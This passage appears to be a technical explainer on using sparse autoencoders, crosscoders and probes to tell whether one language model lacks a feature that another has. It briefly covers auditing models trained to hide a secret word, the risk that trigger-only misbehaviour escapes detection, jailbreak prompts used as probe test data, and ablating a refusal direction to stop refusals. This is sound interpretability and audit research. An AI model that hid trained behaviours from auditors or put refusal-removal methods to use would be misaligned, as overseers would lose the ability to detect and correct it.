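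The researchers compute $\beta$ for both networks and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is exclusive to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both networks have the concept equally. They do this with two kinds of target. The error ratio uses the part of each activation that all the other latents fail to rebuild, so it detects Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activation, so it detects Latent Decoupling. They accept a latent as chat-specific only if both ratios are low:

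| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage example | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decoupling example | 0 | 0.75 |
| Accepted as chat-specific | Below 0.2 | Below 0.5 |

The test rejects both examples. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 0.75 because the base model has the concept on 60 of the chat-only latent's 80 tokens. But the cut-offs allow some overlap, so the latent in the shrinkage example would pass if its concept had a strength of 0.15 in the base model. A chat-specific latent can therefore represent a concept that is weak in the base model rather than absent.

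### How many chat-only latents survived?

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which ranks latents by their activation times the combined length of their decoder vectors. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push a useful base vector to shrink. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents. In the decoupling example, the accurate arrangement uses 100 activations, compared with 160 for the decoupled one. However, the accurate arrangement needs a third latent, so BatchTopK can produce it only if the dictionary has room for one.

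They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. The table counts a latent as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | Of these, false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
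| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents for Gemma were false positives, and very few of the rest were clearly exclusive to the chat model. Only 13 latents in that crosscoder had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK version. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents counted as chat-only by their norm, so the norm missed more than half of the 301.

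These counts depend on the researchers' own test, so their second experiment is important. They took base-model activations, added what selected latents contribute to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. At the start of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking by latent scaling picked out the useful latents. Relative norm is therefore reasonable evidence of a difference between the models in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but poor evidence in an L1 crosscoder.

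### The bias towards shared latents

The zeros in the table don't show that medical or reasoning training added nothing. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had a latent-scaling ratio below 0.2, although none counted as exclusive by norm. Joint training is itself biased toward shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the error in both networks at once. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each network. Its total reduction of 1.2 is larger than that of a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in only one network.

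The allocation argument for ordinary SAEs gives a rough size for this effect. At equal strength and frequency, a latent for a shared feature reduces total reconstruction error by twice as much as a latent for an exclusive feature. An exclusive feature therefore has to be about twice as common as a shared one to get the last latent in the dictionary. With four networks, it has to be about four times as common as one shared by all four.

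Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting active latents separately for each network. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling didn't rise.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves latents for features exclusive to one network. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one group of latents for network A, one for network B and one for both. A latent in A's group has no connection to B, so it doesn't have to compete on reconstructing both networks.

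Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each network. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, which is direct evidence of the bias. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts assigned to latents reserved for one network. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. For someone asking whether a network lacks a feature, however, the misplaced shared concepts recreate the original problem, because they make a network appear to lack a feature it has.

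In a dedicated crosscoder, the relative decoder norm is not evidence of exclusivity, because the design fixes it in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separate test on crosscoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They trained a linear map from one network's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steered each network by adding its version of the vector to the activations during text generation, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Exclusive latents from the dedicated crosscoder received the top exclusivity score more often than the 500 most one-sided latents per network from an ordinary crosscoder. However, the test may make a rare feature look exclusive even when both networks have it, because training the map minimises average squared error and may leave rare features badly translated.

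The dedicated crosscoder found differences that affect behaviour. It had several latents for pro-Chinese-government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and steering with such latents changed the models' answers as expected. The ordinary crosscoder had only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and that latent was less exclusive to one model.

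### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a network one false fact or one odd habit, makes the bias worse because it changes the activations very little. Suppose both networks' activations share a component with a squared length of 100, and fine-tuning adds a new direction with a squared length of 1. A dictionary that leaves out the new direction loses only 1/201 of the total squared length, or about 0.5%. Subtracting one network's activation from the other's cancels the shared component and leaves only the new direction.

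Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add this difference to the training loss:

$$\left\|(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in \text{non-shared}} f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}})\right\|^2$$

Only the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can help predict the difference between the fine-tuned model and the other model. About a tenth of the training text is prompts followed by a response from one of the two models, so any change in behaviour appears more often in the data.

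Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs and a secret word that the model had learned to hint at but not reveal. For each model they examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They report that steering with these latents reliably produced or suppressed the trained behaviour, even though the dictionaries had only about 17,000 to 20,000 latents. Earlier crosscoders didn't find latents with comparable effects. However, a method that examines activation differences without a dictionary did equally well, so the result is better evidence that the new loss repairs crosscoders than that crosscoders are necessary.

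By default, the training data also included the text used for fine-tuning when it was available, although Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The new loss still averages over tokens, so it doesn't solve the problem of rarity. If a model had learned to misbehave only after a particular phrase, and none of the training text contained that phrase or the behaviour, the difference would never appear. The subtraction also requires both networks to use the same coordinates, so the method doesn't carry over to unrelated networks.

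Even a latent found this way may not represent a new feature. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models, because earlier work had found directions that exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the network now uses in new situations.

### One dictionary for several networks

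SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, has separate encoders and decoders for its four language models but a common set of latents. On each token it scales the four networks' latent activations to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen network's activations, so that the dictionary also works when only one network is available. With one network, it explains 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. An ordinary crosscoder for the same four networks explains 57.4%, and only 23.3% on the Gemma model.

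Most of SharedSAE's latents serve all four networks about equally. The training is designed to favor shared latents by rewarding agreement between the networks, so this result isn't evidence that the networks have few exclusive features.

For a more demanding check, Ognev and colleagues took 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability papers. For each, they used eight pairs of matched texts to look for a latent that responded to the concept in all four networks, then checked its strongest activations on other text. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead, and the paper presents six that passed. Latents that share a meaning across networks may still play different roles in them, as scores for how latents relate to a network's inputs and outputs had correlations of only about 0.5 between networks.

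Ognev and colleagues can also attach a new network by training only its encoder and decoder. When they held out each of the four networks in turn and attached it later, it kept about 98% of the variance explained by its own SAE. But a feature found only in the new network gets no latent of its own, and if that feature is rare, leaving it out would hardly change that figure. They note that their average scores give rare tokens too little weight.

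Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, make the activations comparable before they train a dictionary. Each network has a pair of linear adapters that map its activations into and out of a common space of 3,072 dimensions. They then use a single SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, for every network. On the same text, the sets of active latents in two networks have a Jaccard overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, so about 24 of the 32 are the same. The overlap is just as high for OLMo, a network added after the SAE was trained.

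Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a network's own SAE. They define zero usefulness as deleting the activation entirely, which makes almost any reconstruction look good. But replacing the activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raises the network's prediction loss 2.3 to 5.7 times as much as using the network's own SAE does.

Three choices limit what this dictionary can reveal about missing features:

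- Kim and colleagues kept only networks whose activations a simple linear map could match to Llama's. Five of nine candidates failed, including a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, although SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3. The agreement therefore applies to networks chosen for being easy to align.
- They trained the SAE on 400,000 activations, or about 100,000 per network. If the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, a concept at this dictionary's threshold would appear about three times per network, which is very little to learn from.
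- The common space has fewer dimensions than some of the networks. After a round trip through it, OLMo keeps about 73% of its variance and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 only 59%. Features can disappear here before the SAE sees them.

### What a joint dictionary leaves out

In the toy example, A's latent for feature 3 was an orphan both when A was compared with B, which has that feature, and when it was compared with C, which lacks it. If a researcher trains one joint dictionary with two latents on A and B, and another on A and C, neither will have a latent for feature 3, the rarest, so neither comparison will show a difference. Joint training removes the false alarm about B, but it also hides the real difference between A and C. A lack of exclusive latents is weak evidence that two networks have the same features, especially rare ones.

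Dictionary size probably affects real crosscoders too. An independently trained L1 crosscoder for the same two Gemma models had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384, while the one from Minder and colleagues had 3,176 out of 73,728. Minder and colleagues suggest the smaller dictionary as one reason for the difference, but the smaller crosscoder's training text also lacked Gemma's chat format, which triggers many of the chat-only latents.

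Minder and colleagues' larger crosscoders still missed much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models. Over full responses, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error gave predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than combining the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error. So the error contained at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. At the start of a response, however, the dictionary captured much more of it than the error did.

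Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction that matters in both networks but has no close match among the single latents of their joint dictionary. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic and compared it with Llama's decoder vectors for all 131,072 latents. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38. Yet when they translated the vector into Qwen's activation space, using a weighted average of the closest shared latents, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. The vector may combine several features, so this doesn't prove that the dictionary missed one.

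## How can an unlearned feature be told apart from one the network lacks?

If a latent in network A's dictionary has no match in network B's, either B represents the feature and the comparison missed it, or B lacks the feature. Bayes' rule gives the odds of these two explanations from three numbers: the prior probability that B has the feature, how often the comparison finds a match when B has it, and how often it finds one by chance when B doesn't.

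### The weight of a failed match

Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that B shares the feature, $s$ the catch rate and $c$ the chance-match rate. Then

$$P(\text{shared} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-c)}.$$

With a chance-match rate of 2%, a failed match leaves these probabilities that B has the feature after all:

| Catch rate | Even prior odds | 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
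| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 42% | 37% | 84% |
| 30% | 42% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% | 90% |

At a catch rate of 95%, a failed match is strong evidence that B lacks the feature. The middle rows use the match rates that Paulo and Belrose found between two dictionaries of one network, and there the evidence is weak. In the last row, a failed match lowers the probability that B has the feature only from 50% to 49%. With a 90% prior, which might suit a base model and its fine-tuned version, even a 95% catch rate leaves a 31% chance that the feature is there.

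The catch rate has to be specific to this feature, because an average over all latents is far too high for a rare one. Repeating the comparison with more dictionaries of the same kind doesn't help much, because they tend to miss the same features. If B's dictionary is too small to include a concept, ten dictionaries of that size will probably all lack it.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) points out that nobody can check a real network's dictionary against the true features, so researchers have only indirect tests. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

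### Checking the source latent

A missing match matters only if A's latent stands for a feature of A. One way to check is to retrain A's dictionary with, say, five new seeds. A latent with a 75% chance of reappearing each time would be absent from all five about 0.1% of the time, compared with 77% for a latent with a 5% chance. A latent that never reappears may be an artefact, or it may stand for a feature near the frequency threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some highly reproducible latents drifted towards less reproducible directions when a dictionary built from them was briefly trained. They take this as a sign that such directions can be useful for reconstruction and aren't just random artefacts.

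A convincing explanation of the latent isn't enough to show that the network has the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of the same models. Some copies had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Others kept the trained word embeddings, and a third kind had the model's weights from before training. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, so a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

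A language model explained 100 latents per SAE, then used each explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had actually activated the latent. For the larger models, the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while the noise control scored near chance. The usual reconstruction measures were also often similar between the trained and randomised versions.

The latents did differ in how many kinds of token they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

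$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, taken over its strongest examples. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so most of their latents were probably simple token detectors.

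The same control works for a single latent. The researcher trains an SAE on a randomised copy of A and looks for a latent that fires on the same tokens. If one exists, the original latent can arise from the text without anything A learned. Its absence from B's dictionary is then weak evidence that B lacks the feature, because B receives the same text and must have the information at least in its first layers.

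### Testing the second network's behaviour

The next check is to ask B about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could list London boroughs for which the dictionary had no latent. Suppose B gets 15 of 20 four-option questions right. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 4 times in a million, so B has relevant information somewhere.

The questions must not reveal their answers. If the concept is a village in Wales, B might pick the right county from the spelling of the name. A fair test also asks about equally rare villages that A's latent doesn't respond to, and uses questions whose answers can't be guessed from the name.

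Even a high score doesn't show that B has a separate feature for the concept, or that the feature is in the layer the dictionary covers. A low score is weaker evidence. A base model may fail because it doesn't recognise the format of the questions. A network can also represent a property, such as the style of a text, without being able to answer questions about it. If B is a vision or protein model, it may not be possible to test it with questions.

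### Probing the raw activations

A linear probe tests for a concept in B's activations without using B's dictionary. The researcher collects passages with and without the concept, records B's activation $\mathbf{h}$ on each, and trains a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ is high when the concept is present. If the probe works on new passages, the concept can be read from B's activations, whether or not any latent represents it.

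Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared such probes with probes on SAE latents across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a New York address was in Manhattan. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and public dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

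They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Latent-based probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. In a second experiment on 60 datasets, taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could combine tokens too. The latents didn't help on average when examples were scarce (from 2 to 1,024), when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

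Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful, and a dictionary that loses to a probe may still contain the feature. But their result means that a probe on raw activations is usually the more sensitive test for comparing networks. They also found that dictionary size mattered little for these tasks. This doesn't contradict the frequency rule, because many of the properties were probably common enough for the smallest dictionary to learn.

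In one of their examples, a dictionary covers only part of a feature. A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French. If A's dictionary had a latent for living rooms in any language, its correlation with the English-focused latent would be low on multilingual text. A matching rule could then report the feature as missing from B, and only a probe tested on French would show whether B represents living rooms in French text.

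Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a larger gap with a more abstract concept. They looked for harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 training examples, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

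Smith and colleagues don't conclude that this is an unlearned feature, although it looks like one. The network may have no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe may be adding up many smaller ones. In that case the SAE could be working as intended.

### Why a probe can succeed on a network that lacks the feature

In the toy networks, a probe for feature 3 works perfectly on both network B, which has the feature, and network C, which lacks it. C's activation is zero on the tokens where B has feature 3, and every other token has feature 1 or feature 2. The probe works on C because a straight line separates $(0, 0)$ from $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, \sqrt{3})$. There it detects that features 1 and 2 are both absent.

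Adding tokens with no feature at all exposes the mistake. In C, they have the same activation as tokens with feature 3, (0, 0), so no probe can tell the two kinds apart. In B, the two kinds still have different activations. Negative examples should therefore resemble the positive ones in everything except the concept. For a rare mineral, that means passages of the same style and length about other rare minerals.

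Real datasets contain less obvious giveaways. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell human text from ChatGPT's. A latent for full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, and the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. An ordinary probe responded most to punctuation on general text, so it had learned a similar cue. Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they had to clean the data before training the probe.

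As one control, the researcher can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, whose score on new passages should then drop to chance. Training the probe on a copy of B with random weights also helps, because it shows how much of the property is available from the words alone. If the probe does as well on the random copy as on B, it hasn't found anything that B learned.

### Why a probe can fail on a network that has the feature

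The most common reason for an unreliable probe result is too few examples. A probe with at least as many dimensions as training examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly and still be useless on new text. Small test sets also add noise. With 20 positive and 20 negative passages, a probe that guesses at random has an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an AUC of 0.6 is weak evidence that a probe does better than chance. With 200 of each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03.

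The probe may also be reading the wrong token or layer. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20, either by taking the maximum over all tokens in the prompt or by using the marker that ends the user's turn. They suggest the network gathers information about the prompt at that marker. A probe on one token in one layer can't show that B lacks the feature at other tokens or layers.

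A more basic limit comes from superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish between a concept that the activations encode linearly and one that a linear probe can read. The three directions of the toy network, which add up to zero, give a small example. Consider four tokens:

- Two have feature 3 at strength 1. One of them also has feature 1 at strength 3, and the other has feature 2 at strength 3. Their activations are $d_3 + 3d_1$ and $d_3 + 3d_2$.
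- Two lack feature 3. One has feature 1 at strength 1 and the other has feature 2 at strength 1, so their activations are $d_1$ and $d_2$.

The midpoint of the first pair is

$$d_3 + \tfrac{3}{2}(d_1 + d_2) = d_3 - \tfrac{3}{2}d_3 = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_3,$$

and the midpoint of the second pair is $\tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_3$, the same point. No straight line can have the first pair on one side and the second pair on the other, so every linear probe gets at least one of the four wrong. Yet the features are fully recoverable. Only one combination of at most two features, with positive strengths, produces each activation, and a nonlinear search can find it.

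For a network with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has around 4,000. These estimates leave out constant factors. They also concern recovering all the concepts, so many individual concepts will still be easy to read, such as harmful intent, which a probe detects almost perfectly.

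If a linear probe fails, the researcher can try a small neural network as the probe. But a flexible probe may compute the property from simpler information, such as the individual words. The more powerful the probe, the more important it is to compare its results with those of the same probe on a random copy of B.

### Using A's latent as the label

Labelled passages describe what the researcher thinks the latent means, which may be wrong. A regression avoids this by predicting the latent's activation directly. Both networks read the same text, and $v_t$ is the activation of A's latent at position $t$. The researcher fits

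$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b} \sum_t \left(v_t - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t - b\right)^2 + \rho\,\|\mathbf{w}\|^2,$$

where the last term discourages overfitting. The input $\mathbf{z}_t$ is first B's full activation $\mathbf{h}_t$, then the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$, and then the error $\mathbf{h}_t - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$. Because the regression learns its own readout direction, it works between networks with unrelated coordinates. Latent scaling, the test for false chat-only latents, uses A's decoder vector as it stands and so needs shared coordinates.

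If the full activation and the reconstruction error both predict the latent well but the reconstruction predicts it badly, B's dictionary has probably missed the feature. If the reconstruction predicts the latent about as well as the full activation does, B's dictionary already covers the feature, perhaps with several latents, and the matching rule failed to detect it.

In the toy example, the full activation isn't enough to tell B from C. Each network has only three different activations, and a linear function with an offset can take any values at three points that don't lie on a line, so it can predict A's third latent exactly in both networks. The error can tell them apart because it predicts the latent perfectly in B, where it is $(-1, -\sqrt{3})$ on tokens with feature 3 and zero elsewhere, but can't predict it in C, where it is always zero.

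A real dictionary's error can also contain parts of features the dictionary has learned. If it rebuilds each learned feature at 90% of its strength, a tenth of that feature stays in the error, where a regression could pick it up. A successful regression on the error therefore doesn't show by itself that the dictionary missed the feature, and the result has to be compared with a regression on the reconstruction.

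Smith and colleagues made half of this comparison. They trained probes for harmful intent on the SAE's reconstructions but didn't test the error by itself. The AUC was 0.0018 lower than with the full activations on test prompts like those in the training set, and 0.048 lower on prompts from other sources. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, but a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown it.

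For a rare feature, the researcher can't use ordinary text for the regression, since nearly every $v_t$ would be zero. The sample should contain many passages where A's latent fires strongly, along with similar passages where it doesn't.

### Looking for a group of latents

If B's reconstruction contains the feature but no single latent matches it, the researcher can test how many latents are needed to represent it. She ranks B's latents by how much their activation differs between passages with and without the concept, then gives a probe the top one, two, four, eight and so on. If a probe on four latents does as well as a probe on the full activation, the feature is split or composite, not missing.

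A large enough group of latents will always succeed, so the number needed should be compared with a baseline. The best 32 latents from a large dictionary will do better than chance even if none of them is related to the concept. A fair baseline repeats the entire selection process for a random direction.

The group of latents may also change from one training run to the next. On GPT-2, however, unstable latents occupied much the same subspace with every seed. The researcher can therefore check whether the feature lies in the space that a group of latents spans before looking for particular latents.

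In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and each trained on 400 million tokens. One used general text, mostly from the web, and the other used conversations with chatbots. It took a group of more than 32 latents from the general SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

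Under common matching rules, the chat SAE's refusal latent would very likely count as an orphan, with no match in the general SAE, although both SAEs describe the same network.

### Retraining B's dictionary

The most direct test is to give B's dictionary a better chance of learning the feature. The researcher can make the dictionary larger or, with far less compute, train it on text where the concept is more common, as O'Neill and colleagues did for medicine.

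Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on Qwen's base model, to compare the effect of the training text with that of the network. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with general text. A researcher who compared the two networks using dictionaries trained on different text could easily have mistaken the effect of the text for a difference between the networks, and even misjudged which network it favored. The result comes from one small model and one SAE per condition, and the researchers call it preliminary.

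Their benchmark also has a weakness, because an SAE that reconstructs the standard refusal direction poorly could still have learned other parts of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves more than one direction.

Concept-rich text may be hard to find, so *Decoding Dark Matter* starts from a small sample and searches a large collection for similar passages. In one experiment, the researchers used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers as the query and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They then continued training a general SAE of 16,384 latents on this text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword. The specialised SAE had latents for a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given extra training on unselected text. The researchers counted a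 word as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most in the network's output, which is only a rough sign of a feature.

They also tested what happens when a dictionary is missing features. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then tried to repair it by switching off latents related to gender. The table gives its accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession it handled worst:

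| Dictionaries used for the repair | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% |
| Cut to 4,096, then trained on related text | 78.8% |
| 32,768 latents, trained on related text | 88.5% |

Cutting the dictionaries made the repair much less effective, but training on 8 million tokens of related text more than made up for the loss. The specialised dictionaries did slightly better than general ones eight times their size. However, gender isn't a rare concept, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose how many latents to switch off. The experiment shows that retraining can restore missing latents, but not how rare a concept can be for this to work.

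The same researchers tried changing the loss as well as the text. Their tilted loss,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

approaches the average of the individual losses $L_i$ when $t$ is close to zero and the largest of them when $t$ is very high. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, it moves from 2 towards 5. A high $t$ therefore makes training concentrate on the tokens that the dictionary reconstructs worst. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, it lowered the error on rare tokens at the cost of a slightly higher average.

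More relevant training text doesn't always produce the missing latent. When Smith and colleagues continued training their SAEs on chat data, the best single latent for harmful intent improved, but this closed only about half of the gap between it and the linear probe. Training from scratch on chat data did no better, and adding the probe's prompts to the data made no significant difference.

A failure to find the latent in B is informative only if the researcher runs the same retraining on A. If A's new dictionary has the latent and B's doesn't, the method works and B probably lacks the feature or represents it very weakly. If neither has it, the retraining was inadequate. A latent found in B also needs a check, because an SAE can learn token detectors from a network with random weights. The latent counts as a feature B learned only if retraining on a randomised copy of B doesn't produce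 it.

### Does the network use what the probe reads?

Activations contain a great deal of information that has no effect on what the network does next. To find out whether B uses the property, the researcher changes it and watches the output. Kissane and colleagues did this by removing a direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ of length 1 from the activations at every layer and token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

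On 100 harmful instructions, removing the direction of the chat SAE's refusal latent stopped more refusals than removing the direction of the closest latent in the general SAE. Removing the chat latent's direction also worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. This is good evidence that the chat SAE learned something the network uses.

Removing one direction also disturbs others. In the toy network, a token with only feature 1 has the activation $(2, 0)$. Removing $d_3$ turns it into $(1.5, -0.87)$, so the reading for feature 1 falls from 2 to 1.5 although the token never had feature 3. The researcher should therefore check that answers on other subjects stay the same, and that removing random directions has less effect. If removing the direction changes nothing, B may not be using the property, or it may also encode it in another direction, as Joad and colleagues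 suggest for refusal.

### One concept, two dictionaries

Suppose A's dictionary has 12 million alive latents and B's has 1 million. One of A's latents responds to a rare mineral that occurs once in 5 million tokens, and no latent in B's dictionary matches it. By the frequency rule, a feature has an even chance of a latent if it occurs once in 12 million tokens for A's dictionary, or once in 1 million for B's. The mineral is 2.4 times as common as A's threshold but only one-fifth as common as B's.

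If the catch rate is 5%, the failed match only lowers the probability that the network has the feature from 50% to 49%. The text used for matching may also have been too short. If mentions of the mineral are independent, a sample of a million tokens has an 82% chance of containing none.

Retraining all of A's dictionary to check the latent would take a lot of compute. Training a small dictionary on geological text is enough to see whether the latent reappears, and the researcher can use a randomised copy of A to check whether it merely detects the mineral's name. The researcher then asks B what the mineral is made of, what colour it is and where it is mined, and trains a probe on several hundred passages about this mineral and others equally rare.

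How much these results matter depends on how often each test gives the wrong answer. Suppose B would pass the questions 80% of the time if it represents the mineral and 20% of the time if it doesn't, since it might infer the answers from related facts. Suppose also that the probe, with its controls, would succeed 90% of the time if B represents the mineral and 15% of the time if it doesn't.

| Evidence so far | Both tests succeed | Both tests fail |
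|---|---|---|
| Failed match | 49% | 49% |
| Questions | 80% | 20% |
| Probe | 96% | 3% |

The calculation treats the tests as independent. If B can answer the questions only by combining other features, the probe may read the same combination, in which case 96% would be too high.

Suppose both tests succeed and the regression finds the latent in B's error but hardly at all in its reconstruction. The researcher then collects text in which the mineral occurs once in 5,000 tokens. At that frequency, a dictionary of only 16,000 alive latents should have room for it, and 50 million tokens contain 10,000 mentions. The researcher has to do the same retraining on A to confirm that these numbers are sufficient.

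Retraining also helps show whether a latent is missing because the concept was rare in the SAE's training data or in the network's, a question Templeton and colleagues had to leave open. The geological text makes the mineral common in the SAE's training data without changing what B learned. If a matching latent now appears in B and not in its randomised copy, the mineral was too rare in the old dictionary's training data. If a latent appears only in A, B probably never learned to represent the mineral as a separate feature.

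| Outcome | Likely conclusion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A's latent doesn't come back with new seeds | No conclusion about B | The feature is near A's frequency threshold |
| A randomised copy of A has the same latent | The latent detects words, and B has that information too | B drops it in later layers |
| B answers questions about the concept | B has the information somewhere | It combines broader features |
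| B can't answer them | Slight evidence that B lacks the feature | B represents it but can't express it |
| A probe works on B and fails on a random copy | B's activations contain the property | The probe adds up other features, or B doesn't use the property |
| A probe works on A and fails at every layer of B | B probably lacks the feature | Too few examples, or nonlinear coding |
| B's error predicts A's latent and its reconstruction doesn't | The feature is unlearned | Related features that B's dictionary missed |
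| B's reconstruction predicts A's latent | B's dictionary covers the feature | The prediction relies on features that occur together |
| A few of B's latents do as well as the full activation | The feature is split or composite | The selection found a giveaway in the data |
| Retraining produces the latent in B but not in a random copy | The feature was unlearned | The new latent fires on the same text for another reason |
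| Retraining produces the latent in A but not in B | B probably lacks the feature | B represents it weakly or in several dimensions |
| Removing the direction changes only B's output about the concept | B uses the feature | The direction mixes several related features |
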